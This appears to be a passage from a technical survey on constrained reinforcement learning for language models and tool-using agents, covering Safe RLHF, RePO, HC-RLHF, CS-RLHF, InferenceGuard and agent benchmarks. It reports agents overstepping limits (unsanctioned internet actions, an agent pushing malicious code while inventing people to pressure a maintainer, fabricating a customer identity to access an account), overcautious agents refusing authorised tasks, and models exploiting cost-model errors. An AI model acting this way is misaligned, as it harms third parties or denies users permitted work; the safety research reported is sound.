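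Slater's condition matters because it bounds the multiplier. *Provably Efficient Primal-Dual Reinforcement Learning for CMDPs with Non-stationary Objectives and Constraints* (2022) derives the bound

λ* ≤ (best reward within the limit − reward of the safer policy) / ζ,

where λ* is the best multiplier. For the careful-or-reckless agent with a budget of 0.1, the best policy earns 11, while careful work earns 10 and leaves a slack of 0.1. The bound is therefore (11 − 10)/0.1 = 10, which is exactly the best multiplier.

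As the budget d shrinks, the multiplier grows in some problems but not in others. In the careful-or-reckless example, it stays at 10, and at d = 0 any multiplier above 10 makes careful work the best choice. For the earlier agent that gains √p by accepting a probability p of one violation, the best multiplier is 1/(2√d). This is 5 at d = 0.01 and 50 at d = 0.0001, and it grows without limit as d approaches zero.

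This can't happen if there are finitely many states and actions. Chen, Zhang and Wen (2022), in *A Near-Optimal Primal-Dual Method for Off-Policy Learning in CMDP*, write such a problem as a linear program, and any linear program with a solution has finite multipliers. Without slack, though, the designer has no bound on the size of the multipliers before training.

With a softmax policy, λ grows without limit even when a finite multiplier would be enough. The policy's average cost never reaches zero, so each exact update raises λ a little. If λ levelled off, the violation probability would fall only in inverse proportion to the number of updates. The sum of those probabilities would then grow without limit, like 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, so λ can't level off.

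Learning to meet a strict limit also takes more data when the slack is small, even if the limit applies only to the average. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) shows that if the agent may exceed an average limit by a small amount, it needs about as much data as it would without a constraint. If the finished policy must not exceed the limit at all, the data needed grows with 1/ζ², where ζ is the slack, so a tenth of the slack requires a hundred times as much data. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (2022) proves that no algorithm can avoid this growth when the agent learns from a simulator.

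With some slack, an algorithm can allow for its own errors by aiming below the limit. To keep the true average under 0.1, for instance, it might train with a budget of 0.08. Chen, Zhang and Wen use this method to learn safe policies from recorded data. They also prove that without Slater's condition, any learner will break the limit in some problems, by an amount that shrinks no faster than one over the square root of the number of samples. Their proof allows negative costs, so the exact rate need not apply to a zero budget with non-negative costs, though an algorithm still has no lower budget to aim for in that case.

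A small positive budget can avoid these problems. Mestres and colleagues achieve the same effect by modifying the costs so that an episode with no violations totals −δ, which gives a perfectly safe policy a slack of δ. Another option is to use no multiplier and block any action that would exceed the remaining budget.

When a policy is almost perfectly safe, most training batches also contain no violations to learn from, as with policy B. Costs that rise gradually near a hazard give the agent a signal before any violation. In a simulator, the designer can also start episodes near the hazard.

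### Harm that the cost function misses

All these methods, strict or loose, limit the cost the designer defined. If the agent has to learn that cost, it also needs reliable margins of error, as MASE does. Wachi and colleagues say that finding margins that work in general is highly challenging, and a learned cost model can be wrong in ways that its margins don't reflect. Even perfect margins measure only how well the agent knows the cost function, which may not capture the harm the designer wants to prevent.

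Mistakes in the cost function affect strict and loose limits differently. Suppose the function wrongly assigns a cost of 1 to opening the staff handbook. With an average budget of 0.1, the agent can still open the handbook in one task out of ten, but with a strict budget of zero it can never open it. If the function assigns no cost to a harmful action, neither limit prevents it.

A stricter limit can even hide harm by shifting it to actions whose harm isn't measured. Suppose the office agent earns a reward of 10 for including a colleague's salary in a report. The salary is in the payroll file, which incurs a cost of 1 when opened, and in a forgotten spreadsheet, which incurs no cost but takes longer to find, reducing the reward to 9. With an average cost budget of 0.1, the best policy uses the payroll file in one episode out of ten and the spreadsheet in the rest. With a strict budget of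 zero, it always uses the spreadsheet. The measured cost falls from 0.1 to zero, but the agent still discloses a salary in every episode.

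## What happens when language models are trained or steered under these constraints?

When a language model answers a prompt, the prompt is the starting state, each action adds a token (a word or part of a word), and the finished response is the episode. Nobody has a formula for how harmful a response is, so developers train a second model to score it. The constraint limits this learned cost, which can be wrong.

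### Safe RLHF

Developers often fine-tune language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and developers train the language model to score well on the reward model. In *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), crowdworkers labelled each response safe or unsafe after checking it against 14 categories of harm, then ranked pairs of responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer ranks higher for helpfulness and a refusal ranks higher for harmlessness, so a single ranking would have mixed the two judgements.

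A reward model, R, was trained on the helpfulness rankings, and a cost model, C, was trained on the harmlessness rankings and safety labels. C learns from the rankings to give the more harmful response a higher cost, and from the labels to give harmful responses positive costs and harmless ones negative costs.

Dai and colleagues first wrote the constraint for every response y that the model might give to any prompt x:

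C(x, y) ≤ 0.

They then relaxed it to an average over prompts and responses,

E[C(x, y)] + d ≤ 0,

because guaranteeing the safety of every possible response is "not straightforward using RL methods". Here d is a safety margin, not a budget, so d = 5 requires an average cost of −5 or less. A Lagrange multiplier enforces the limit.

The parameter d was meant to control the probability of a harmful response, but an average of signed costs controls it only loosely. Suppose every harmless response costs −10 and every harmful one costs 5. Up to two thirds of responses can be harmful with d = 0, and up to one third with d = 5. If the harmless responses became safer, at −20 each, the permitted share of harmful ones with d = 5 would rise from one third to 60%. Markov's inequality can't bound the probability of harm here because it requires non-negative costs.

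### When safe answers pay for unsafe ones

*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls this problem "safety compensation". In its example, a model's answers to two prompts have costs of −10 and 5. The average is −2.5, so the model satisfies the expected-cost limit even though its second answer is harmful.

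Their method, RePO, replaces C with max(C, 0), which turns the two costs into 0 and 5. The average is now 2.5, and the model fails. Training maximises

E[R] − β KL(π, π_ref) − λ E[max(C, 0)],

where the KL term measures how far the model has moved from the original model, π_ref, and β sets the price of moving. Since max(C, 0) is never negative, its average is zero only if C ≤ 0 with probability one. RePO therefore aims to limit each response. Peng and colleagues also describe this as a constraint on every prompt, but a limit on the average for each prompt would be weaker, because safe answers to a prompt could still offset unsafe answers to the same prompt.

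This is a zero budget on a non-negative cost, so λ can only rise. Peng and colleagues note that Slater's condition may fail, and they cap λ to keep training under control. Their algorithm also weakens the penalty. It sorts each batch into safe and unsafe responses and trains on helpfulness alone for the safe ones. For the unsafe ones, it combines helpfulness with λ times the cost, then divides by 1 + λ. The weight on cost is therefore λ/(1 + λ), which never exceeds 1, so however large λ grows, an unsafe response can't outweigh the helpfulness of the safe ones in the way the formula implies.

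Peng and colleagues compared RePO with Safe RLHF and with SACPO, which trains directly on preference pairs, first for one goal and then for the other. The starting models were Alpaca-7B, which had no safety training, and Llama3.2-3B:

| Model and method | Average cost | Safe according to the cost model | Safe according to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, before training | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
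| Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| SACPO | −8.32 | 80.7% | 59.5% |
| RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B, before safety training | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| SACPO | 4.12 | 53.7% | 25.0% |
| RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

When Safe RLHF was applied to Alpaca-7B, the average cost was 12.5 below the limit of zero, yet the cost model still rated 9% of responses harmful. With RePO, the share was 4%. The RePO model also scored higher for helpfulness than the original model, while the Safe RLHF model scored lower. For this comparison, Peng and colleagues used Safe RLHF and SACPO models released by other teams, so the training may have differed in other ways. On Llama3.2-3B, they trained the models for all three methods themselves, and the harmful share was 9% with RePO, compared with 23% with Safe RLHF.

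In a second experiment, which isolates the mechanism better, Peng and colleagues started from a model whose average cost was already below zero, although nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Further training with the expected-cost limit didn't make it safer, but training with the rectified cost steadily reduced the number of unsafe responses.

RePO still falls far short of enforcing a strict limit. The cost model used in the table also supplied the training signal, so the language model may have learned to exploit the cost model's mistakes. GPT-4 rated 28% of RePO's Alpaca responses unsafe, though it mostly judged responses to prompts other than those in the table.

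### Testing the average before release

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, keep the limit on average cost but test it before releasing a model. Their method, HC-RLHF, sets some prompts aside. After training, the model answers those m prompts, and the algorithm calculates an upper confidence bound on its average cost:

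sample average + t × (standard deviation)/√m.

The factor t comes from Student's t-distribution and depends on the permitted error, δ. If the bound is at or below a threshold τ, the algorithm returns the model. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the developer can go back to the base model.

The algorithm returns a model with an average cost above τ with probability at most δ. With δ = 0.1, this happens in at most one run in ten, but a model that passes can still give harmful responses more than one time in ten. For example, suppose 4,000 test responses have an average cost of −1 and a standard deviation of 5. At δ = 0.1, the upper bound on the average cost is about −0.9, so the model passes at τ = 0. If its costs follow a normal distribution, 42% of its responses are harmful.

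HC-RLHF uses a more cautious constraint in training than in its test. The training constraint adds a multiple of the standard deviation to the average cost, which discourages mixing very safe responses with harmful ones. This may be why HC-RLHF produced fewer harmful responses than Safe RLHF in the experiments, even though its formal guarantee covers only the average cost.

The threshold is harder to interpret than in Safe RLHF because Chittepu and colleagues train their cost model on rankings alone, without safety labels. A ranking depends only on the difference between two costs, so adding 10 to every cost would fit the rankings equally well. Training therefore doesn't set zero at the boundary between harmless and harmful, and a guarantee at τ = 0 may not correspond to that boundary.

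In 30 runs with a small model, Qwen2-1.5B, and δ = 0.1, HC-RLHF never returned a model that violated the limit. Thirty runs without a violation put the failure rate at 9.5% or less with 95% confidence, just under the 10% that δ allows. That bound assumes independent runs, and these were not fully independent because they resampled the same data. Every candidate model also passed its safety test, so the experiment didn't show whether the test would reject an unsafe one.

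Chittepu and colleagues then tried stricter thresholds on Llama3.2-3B, with one run at each. Safe RLHF met thresholds of 0, −4 and −7 but missed −9 and −12, while HC-RLHF met all five. On 100 new prompts, GPT-4 judged the HC-RLHF response less harmful than the Safe RLHF response in 46% of cases and more harmful in 29%.

The guarantee assumes that the mix of prompts stays the same after release. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that users may rephrase harmful requests to avoid detection, and that requests rare in training may become common.

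### Comparing the whole distribution

A designer who wants to limit more than the mean can require the trained model to be no worse than a reference model at every level of cost. This is called first-order stochastic dominance:

P(C > x) ≤ P(C_ref > x) for every x.

This condition is demanding. For example, neither of the office agent's policies dominates the other, because policy A has violations in more episodes but only policy B ever has more than one. A weaker version compares the expected excess, E[max(C − x, 0)], at every x. Policy A then dominates policy B, because both average 0.1 violations and policy B has the larger excess at every level above zero. This version amounts to limiting CVaR at every tail size to the reference model's CVaR at that size.

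Dominance is a relative standard, so if a fifth of the reference model's responses are harmful, a fifth of the new model's can be too. It also pools all prompts. Policy C always breaks the rules on payroll queries, but it passes with policy A as the reference because the two policies have the same distribution of total cost.

### A fixed penalty on the average

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, replace the multiplier with a fixed penalty that applies only above the limit. Their method, CS-RLHF, maximises

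E[R] − λ max(E[C] − d, 0).

A fixed penalty on only the cost above the budget can make an agent use exactly its budget. For the agent that is reckless in a fraction q of episodes, with a budget of 0.1, the objective is 10 + 10q − λ max(q − 0.1, 0), and the best choice is q = 0.1 for any λ above 10. An ordinary fixed penalty on all costs never makes q = 0.1 the only best choice.

It is also the best choice under the expected-cost limit, so CS-RLHF permits the same reckless episodes. RePO applies the maximum to each response and then averages the results, while CS-RLHF averages the costs first. With costs of −10 and 5 and a limit of zero, RePO's penalty is 2.5λ and CS-RLHF's is zero. Pandit and colleagues' cost model gives scores between 0 and 1, so costs can't be negative, but safe responses can still offset harmful ones. If safe responses score 0.05 and harmful ones 0.95, a limit of 0.1 allows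 one harmful response in 18.

Pandit and colleagues say that their objective works in expectation, not for each response, and argue that a worst-case limit would make training brittle. Yet they also criticise Lagrangian training for guaranteeing safety only on average, because jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training) make guarantees for individual responses essential. RePO's penalty is a compromise, since it counts every harmful response without training only on the worst one.

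The word "certifiable" refers to a theorem about the best solution of the penalised problem. If rewards never exceed R_max in size and λ ≥ R_max/ε, that solution earns at least as much reward as the best policy within the cost limit, and its average cost exceeds the limit by at most ε. (If rewards can be negative as well as positive, two policies can differ by 2R_max, so the minimum λ doubles.) With R_max = 10 and ε = 0.01, λ would have to be at least 1,000. In practice, Pandit and colleagues choose a moderate λ by experiment, without using R_max. The theorem also doesn't show that training reaches the best solution.

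### When the cost model is wrong

Much of the improvement in CS-RLHF may come from its new cost model. Pandit and colleagues argue that Safe RLHF's cost model reacts more to alarming words than to meaning. In one example, a novelist asks how a character could pick a lock, and the response says that picking it isn't realistic without a lockpick and suggests calling a locksmith. Safe RLHF's model scored the response 0.80, which counts as unsafe, and the new model scored it 0.05.

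They also identify a problem with training on rankings. Ranking k responses gives k(k − 1)/2 comparisons but only k safety labels, so 20 responses give 190 comparisons and 20 labels. When two harmless responses differ slightly, each comparison pushes their costs apart, and enough comparisons can push one cost above zero even though the response is labelled harmless. Pandit and colleagues construct a case where this happens with five responses.

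Their alternative is a classifier trained on 2,500 responses that people had labelled safe or unsafe. To compare it with Safe RLHF's cost model, they had both language models answer 1,000 prompts and asked human experts to check the responses that each cost model marked safe:

| Responses from | Cost model | Marked safe | Safe according to experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Safe RLHF | 94 | 86 |
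| Safe RLHF | CS-RLHF | 786 | 714 |
| CS-RLHF | Safe RLHF | 230 | 217 |
| CS-RLHF | CS-RLHF | 898 | 842 |

Safe RLHF's cost model wrongly flagged at least 628 of its own language model's responses. A language model trained under a strict limit on such a cost would have to avoid many harmless answers. The new classifier accepts far more harmless answers, but it is no better at keeping harmful responses out of the set it marks safe. Experts judged 6% to 9% of that set unsafe, so even a language model that always satisfied a limit on the classifier's score could cause harm fairly often.

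These figures are hard to reconcile with those of Peng and colleagues, who found that Safe RLHF's cost model rated 91% of Safe RLHF's responses safe, compared with 9% here. Different prompts may explain some of the difference. The scoring scale may too, since Pandit and colleagues report scores like 0.80, while the original model's boundary between safe and unsafe is zero.

The jailbreak results also depend on the judge. On 120 unseen jailbreak prompts, CS-RLHF gave 106 safe responses and Safe RLHF gave 22, according to the cost model used to train CS-RLHF. Human judges saw a smaller difference. Over 1,172 prompts, including jailbreaks, they found CS-RLHF's response less harmful 677 times and Safe RLHF's 455 times, with 40 ties. Because CS-RLHF changes both the cost model and the penalty, these comparisons can't separate their effects.

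### Tracking the budget while the model writes

Safe RLHF and its successors adjust the language model's weights. *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) introduces InferenceGuard, which keeps the weights fixed and selects among continuations the model generates. It adapts Sauté RL to text, so it aims to limit the total cost of each response.

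The response starts with a budget of 10, which the program updates after each token by Sauté RL's rule. The search works in blocks of 32 tokens:

1. The language model proposes 128 continuations.
2. The program gives a large penalty, n, to any continuation that has used up the budget or that a critic expects to use it up. It ranks the others by how helpful the finished response is likely to be.
3. It keeps the best quarter and extends those in the next round.
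4. After at most 128 tokens, it returns the best finished response.

The critic is a network with about 0.7 billion parameters. It uses the language model's internal state and the remaining budget to predict whether any budget will be left at the end and how good the response will be. Ji and colleagues trained it on five responses to each training prompt, sampled from the language model without search, so it predicts how an unguided continuation would turn out. The search can also run without a critic when the cost model can score unfinished text.

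If all the continuations in a block fail, the program tries once more, avoiding the tokens that appeared at the same positions in the failed attempts. If the second attempt also fails, the program continues with what it has.

### What the theorem covers

Ji and colleagues carry over the third theorem of Sauté RL as their main theorem. If the penalty for exceeding the budget is infinite, an optimal policy with a finite expected cost stays within the budget with probability one.

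The supporting results use Sauté RL's conditions, including bounded and non-negative costs, adapted to a finite set of tokens. They also require the language model's internal state to contain enough information to determine the cost and the next state. Under these assumptions, a policy that is optimal for the internal states is also optimal for the text.

The theorem describes an optimal policy but doesn't show that the search finds it. For instance, the critic accepts a continuation if it estimates a more than 50% chance of finishing within budget, which is a reasonable rule for a search but much weaker than almost-sure safety.

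Ji and colleagues describe the result as safety "with a probability approaching one", which they treat as equivalent to almost-sure safety. The two differ because a probability can approach one as something else grows, such as the number of samples, without ever reaching it. If each sampled response independently has a 5% chance of being within budget, all 128 samples exceed the budget for about 0.14% of prompts. If the chance is 1%, they all exceed it for about 28% of prompts. The success of a finite search therefore depends heavily on how often the language model produces acceptable text.

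### Why one model reached 100% and the other 91%

Ji and colleagues tested InferenceGuard on Alpaca-7B and on Beaver-7B-v3, a model that already had safety training. The prompts came from a dataset with 3,400 test prompts. A response counted as safe if its total cost was at most 10. The baselines either tracked the budget or subtracted a fixed multiple of the cost, with λ = 5. Best-of-200 generates 200 candidates and picks one, while beam search selects block by block:

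| Method | Alpaca: safe | Alpaca: reward | Beaver: safe | Beaver: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 29.5% | 6.15 | 75.9% | 5.83 |
| Best-of-200, fixed price | 54.2% | 5.25 | 85.8% | 6.61 |
| Best-of-200, budget | 60.1% | 7.51 | 97.8% | 9.01 |
| Beam search, fixed price | 50.2% | 6.58 | 87.4% | 8.63 |
| Beam search, budget | 58.9% | 8.29 | 97.4% | 10.31 |
| InferenceGuard | 88.1% | 7.08 | 99.7% | 10.26 |
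| InferenceGuard with critic | 91.04% | 6.81 | 100% | 10.27 |

The program returned an over-budget response for 9% of prompts with Alpaca-7B and for none with Beaver-7B-v3. The same theorem applies to both models, so the difference more likely comes from how many safe candidates each one generates. Alpaca-7B rarely produces safe text unaided. At the last step, a large enough penalty makes the program rank any response within budget above any response over it, so when it returned an over-budget response, probably no surviving candidate was within budget.

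The program could close most of this gap by returning a fixed refusal, whose cost it has checked beforehand, when no candidate is within budget. The total cost, as measured by the cost model, would then stay within budget for every prompt, but answers to difficult prompts would be less helpful.

The 100% result also comes from a finite test. If the test covered all 3,400 prompts, the failure rate on similar prompts is at most about 0.09%, with 95% confidence. That bound would not apply to prompts written to defeat the search, because they would differ from the test prompts. Ji and colleagues leave jailbreaks to future work.

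### Negative costs and a non-negative theorem

InferenceGuard's budget tracking, like Sauté RL's, relies on non-negative costs. Ji and colleagues call this assumption natural for language models because unsafe text incurs a penalty. But they use a cost model from the Safe RLHF project that assigns harmless text a negative cost, and they report negative average costs, which would be impossible if every cost were non-negative. InferenceGuard with a critic averages −1.01 on Alpaca-7B and −2.94 on Beaver-7B-v3.

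If the program subtracts these negative costs from the budget, the budget grows whenever the text is harmless. Several polite sentences could then raise the budget enough to allow a harmful one, which is safety compensation within a single response. Replacing each negative cost with zero would prevent this, but the paper doesn't mention such a step.

The reported averages may measure something other than the total that counts against the budget. Without steering, 70.5% of Alpaca-7B's responses went over 10, which alone would add more than 7 to the average total. For the average to be 1.33, as reported, the remaining responses would have to average about −19. The reported average more plausibly refers to a different score, such as one score for the whole response. In that case, the program may well have used non-negative totals, and the theorem's assumption could hold.

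### Steering with a fixed price

The fixed-multiplier baselines are the decoding-time counterpart of Lagrangian training with a constant multiplier λ. They choose the candidate with the highest reward − λ × cost. Suppose one response has a reward of 10 and a cost of 8, and another has a reward of 6 and a cost of 4. Both fit a budget of 10, so budget tracking picks the first for its higher reward. With λ = 5, the scores are −30 and −14, so these baselines pick the second. Ji and colleagues report that Lagrangian steering gives up reward in this way on answers that were already safe.

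With 500 candidates on Alpaca-7B, doubling the fixed penalty weight λ from 5 to 10 raised the share of safe responses only from 52% to 54% and lowered the average reward from 6.04 to 5.51. Budget tracking with the same number of candidates reached 66% and a reward of 7.78, but its average cost was higher, at 0.42 compared with −1.27 for the fixed penalty at λ = 5. This looks like the difference between a low average cost and a low rate of violations, but part of it may arise because the penalty and the budget apply to different scores.

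ARGS, which selects low-cost text one token at a time, produced safe responses from Beaver-7B-v3 98.4% of the time when the cost model guided it, but the average reward was 0.01. Its sample answers are mostly broken sentences that never address the question. InferenceGuard avoids this by comparing longer blocks that the language model wrote itself, but it is slower. With the critic, a response took 71 seconds on Alpaca-7B, compared with 1.1 seconds without steering.

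## What do these formulations mean for agents that act over many steps?

When a language model only answers questions, any harm depends on what people do with its answers. A tool-using agent can cause harm directly, because a program executes its output as commands to a mail client, a file system or a payment service. If the agent deletes the only copy of a file or emails a customer list to a stranger, it can't undo the damage with later commands.

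These agents also work through long tasks, often without seeing the facts that make an action harmful. For example, a request to clear out a folder doesn't show who owns the files in it. Yang, Mi and colleagues (2026) point out in *AGENTBOUNDARY* that evidence about permission may emerge only while the agent works. In their model, a judge hidden from the agent decides whether the agent did something forbidden, based on the agent's actions and their results. A per-state limit can therefore be clear to the designer but depend on something the agent doesn't know.

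### One policy in a million episodes

Developers run many copies of the same trained policy. If each episode has a 0.1% chance of going wrong, about 1,000 in a million episodes will go wrong. Reducing the expected number to at most one would require a chance of at most one in a million per episode, which is far lower than ordinary testing can establish.

The copies may also fail together. Suppose a company runs 10,000 episodes a day. If each fails independently with probability 0.1%, about ten fail every day, and staff can deal with them as they come. Now suppose that every episode fails on one day in a thousand, for instance when a supplier's website is down, and none fails on other days. The long-run rate is still 0.1%, but all 10,000 failures come on the same day. Both cases satisfy the same expected-cost, chance and CVaR limits on single episodes, although the second may be far worse.

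Even a limit that holds in every episode can permit a large total. If the office agent may disclose at most 50 customer records per episode, it can disclose 50 million over a million episodes. When the harm depends on the total across copies of the agent, the copies need a shared budget.

### How each limit would judge 122 test runs

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body, tests what advanced models can do. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes a July 2026 evaluation in which agents tried to solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. In the most serious case, an agent proposed malicious code to a real open-source project and invented people to pressure the maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

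The test conditions were deliberately permissive. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. It hadn't told the agents to avoid deceiving people, and in a number of runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the intended scope. The figures therefore don't estimate how often publicly available models behave like this, but they show how the formulations differ on real data:

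| | All runs | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Five other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 122 | 43 | 35 | 44 |
| Unsanctioned actions | 19 | 17 | 2 | 0 |
| Runs with any | 10 (8%) | 9 (21%) | 1 (3%) | 0 |
| Average per run | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.06 | 0 |
| Average per affected run | 1.9 | 1.9 | 2 | – |

The pooled result exceeds an expected-cost limit of 0.1 actions per run but meets a limit of 0.2. Anthropic's Mythos 5 averages 0.4 actions per run, and the pooled figure is lower only because the other models made up most of the runs. The pooled result also meets a chance limit of 10%, but Mythos 5 does not.

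The average also depends on what counts as one incident. AISI says that the 19 actions fell into a few connected behaviours rather than being separate incidents. Counting all the actions in a run as one incident would halve the average to 0.08, but the chance of any violation would stay at 8%.

The worst 10% of runs contain all 19 actions, so their CVaR is about 1.6 actions per run. The worst 1% is little more than one run, so its CVaR depends on how the actions were spread across runs. Given the totals, the worst run could contain anywhere from 2 to 9 actions, which puts the CVaR between 2 and 7.7. Since most of the activity came from one agent, the true figure may be well above 2.

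A single run with an unsanctioned action violates both an almost-sure limit with a budget of zero and a per-state ban on such actions. The affected run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol contained two, so it also violates a budget of one action per run.

Late actions matter too. In the institute's technical report, the timeline of the most serious case covers 34.5 hours (reproduced in Willison, 2026). If the agent took one step a minute, a discount factor of 0.99 would give an action at the end of that period a weight of about one in a billion.

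None of these figures accounts for how the runs affected one another. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, along with accounts and other material that later agents found and reused. The runs were not independent, so the usual confidence bounds don't apply. An action in one episode can also cause costs in a later one. If an agent leaves a login that a later agent misuses, the misuse counts against the later episode, so the first agent can stay within its budget.

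### Rules that get lost in a long history

A long history can weaken a constraint even when nobody has withdrawn it. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* with 103 tasks involving files, email, money, calendars and devices, network requests and scripts. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete a data file but back it up first. After a long, harmless conversation about other subjects, the user asks the agent to resume the task. In one version the user repeats the backup rule, and in the other the rule appears only in the original request.

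The table shows how often agents completed the task but broke the rule, averaged over five repetitions. STAR-Guard, in the last column, is a protective program that Shen and colleagues built:

| Model | Rule repeated | Rule only in history | Rule only in history, with STAR-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.0% | 12.4% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.2% | 9.7% | 0.2% |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.2% | 8.9% | 0.0% |
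| Kimi-K2.6 | 2.9% | 9.7% | 0.0% |
| Qwen-3.6 | 0.6% | 9.5% | 1.2% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.5% | 31.1% | 1.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.5% | 25.0% | 7.2% |

With a short history, GPT-5.5 broke the rule in only 1% of cases, whether or not the user repeated it. The problem therefore occurs when the history is long and the user doesn't repeat the rule.

The conversations were only about 6,000 tokens long, and the models failed to apply the rule even though it was still in their input. In longer work, software often summarises or drops old messages to save space, which may remove the rule entirely.

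Shen and colleagues also prove what happens if the risk persists. Suppose that at each opportunity for a violation the chance is at least ε, given that none has happened yet. After n opportunities, the probability of at least one violation is at least

1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ.

If each resumed task carried a 12.4% risk, 20 tasks would include a violation with probability 93%. Over an endless series, a violation becomes certain because the risk stays the same. If the risk instead started at one half and halved at every opportunity, it would always be positive, but the agent would have a 29% chance of never committing a violation. A chance constraint on an agent that works for months without a clear end to its episode therefore needs to cover a fixed period, such as a day or a task.

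Shen and colleagues didn't test remaining budgets, but their experiment suggests that a language model could lose track of them too. Sauté RL assumes that the policy sees the remaining budget z at every step. A language model that has to work out z from its own history may overlook an earlier disclosure, just as it overlooks an earlier rule. If the software has dropped the relevant messages, the model can't work out z at all, like the memoryless policy in the search example.

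The program that executes the agent's commands should therefore track how much of the cost budget remains. It can subtract each cost as it occurs, show the model the remaining budget before every step, and block any command whose cost would exceed it. The wrapper in Sauté RL already subtracts costs this way and includes the remaining budget in the state the agent observes.

STAR-Guard does something similar for rules. When a user states a rule, a language model extracts it and turns it into an executable check. When a later task matches the rule, STAR-Guard adds the rule to the request and checks each command before it runs. It can perform a missing step, such as a backup, or block the command. With STAR-Guard, GPT-5.5 completed 94.0% of the tasks safely, up from 76.3%, so the gain in safety didn't come from doing less of the work.

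GPT-5.5 had no violations in 515 runs, but these were five repetitions of 103 tasks. If we treat each task as one observation, the 95% upper bound on the violation rate is about 2.9%. The protection fails if the language model doesn't recognise a rule when the user states it, or doesn't recognise that the rule covers a later task.

### What checking every action does to the task

An external check can make an agent safer and still leave it unable to do its job. In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) ran 2,970 episodes of a benchmark in which agents serve simulated airline and shop customers and must follow written policies, such as confirming a customer's identity before changing an order. A basic agent acted directly. Two others planned each action and then had the same language model check it, and one of these also included the policy in the checker's instructions. The models,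 GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, were fairly small.

The agents completed between 5% and 29% of tasks, depending on the model, domain and agent design, but never completed more than 5.3% without breaking a rule. With the policy check, GPT-OSS-20B completed 21.5% of the shop tasks, and 0.6% safely. Its most common violation there was inventing an identifier. When one customer hesitated to give personal details, the basic agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, and the tool gave it access to an account.

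The checks reportedly intercepted 94% of this model's non-compliant proposals in the shop tasks. That figure probably covers only violations the checker could recognise, since nearly all the completed tasks still contained a violation. Even a true rate of 94% would be weak protection over many steps. If misses are independent, an agent that makes ten non-compliant proposals per episode would get at least one past the checks in 46% of episodes.

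Allowing more turns didn't solve the problem. In a separate test with GPT-OSS-20B in the shop, Sah and colleagues varied the limit from 10 to 80 turns. Raising it from 15 to 30 increased completed tasks from 3.2% to 5.2%, but raising it further didn't help, and safe completion stayed near zero throughout. In the main experiment, the same model had completed about 21% of these tasks with a limit of 15. Sah and colleagues warn against comparing completion rates between the two experiments because the simulated customers behave randomly, but the gap looks too large for chance alone.

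The check was also not a strict constraint, because if it rejected three proposals in one turn, the program executed the last one anyway. This happened in 28 episodes, only one of which succeeded, so stopping the agent instead would have lost at most one success. The main drawback of checking was the extra computation, which raised the number of tokens processed to between 2.0 and 2.8 times that of the basic agent.

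A strict filter guarantees only that certain actions don't happen. To complete the task, the policy must be able to find another way after a rejection, and these agents rarely found one.

### Quitting as the safe action

Several results about strict limits assume that the agent always has a harmless action available. For a tool-using agent, that action is often to stop and explain why. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 language models on 144 simulated tasks with incomplete instructions, such as granting a visitor access to a house when the visitor's identity is unclear. One prompt only said that the agent could quit, while another told it to quit whenever it couldn't rule out negative consequences or needed more information to act safely.

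The second prompt raised the average safety score by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3 and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. Merely offering the option to quit raised safety by 0.17. Claude 4 Sonnet improved most, from 1.01 to 2.22, and quit 72% of the tasks. Llama 3.1 8B never quit under the second prompt, and its safety score fell slightly.

The loss of helpfulness was small on these tasks but would probably be larger in ordinary work. The tasks left out information on purpose, and most models scored only around 1 out of 3 for helpfulness before anyone told them to quit. An agent that abandoned 72% of well-specified tasks would be much less useful. The safety score is also an average, so it could rise by 0.40 while a few dangerous episodes remain. And quitting helps only if the agent does it before starting anything like the unstoppable script.

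Agents can also be too cautious. Yang and colleagues built pairs of tasks that use the same tools and workflow. One task in each pair looks risky but is authorised, while the other looks routine but requires a forbidden action. Among 17 combinations of model and agent software, GPT-5.5 acted safely in 99.5% of the forbidden tasks but completed only 28.7% of the authorised ones. A version of Qwen3.8-27B without safety training acted safely in only 66.4% of the forbidden tasks but completed 90.2% of the authorised ones. A limit on violations alone would favour GPT-5.5, even though it failed to complete most of the authorised tasks.

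### Constraints in the formula and in the training

Yang and colleagues write the agent's goal as a constrained problem:

maximise P(the agent completes an authorised task) subject to P(unsafe action in an episode) ≤ ε.

This is a joint chance constraint. The probability also averages over tasks, so policy C could satisfy it if payroll queries were rare enough.

But their training method doesn't enforce ε. They train a separate model on examples of corrected reasoning, then use it to rewrite the agent's reasoning before each action. The agent then chooses its action again. Across ten combinations of model and software, this raised completion of the authorised tasks that look risky by an average of 18.2 percentage points, and safety on the forbidden tasks that look routine by an average of 5.4 points.

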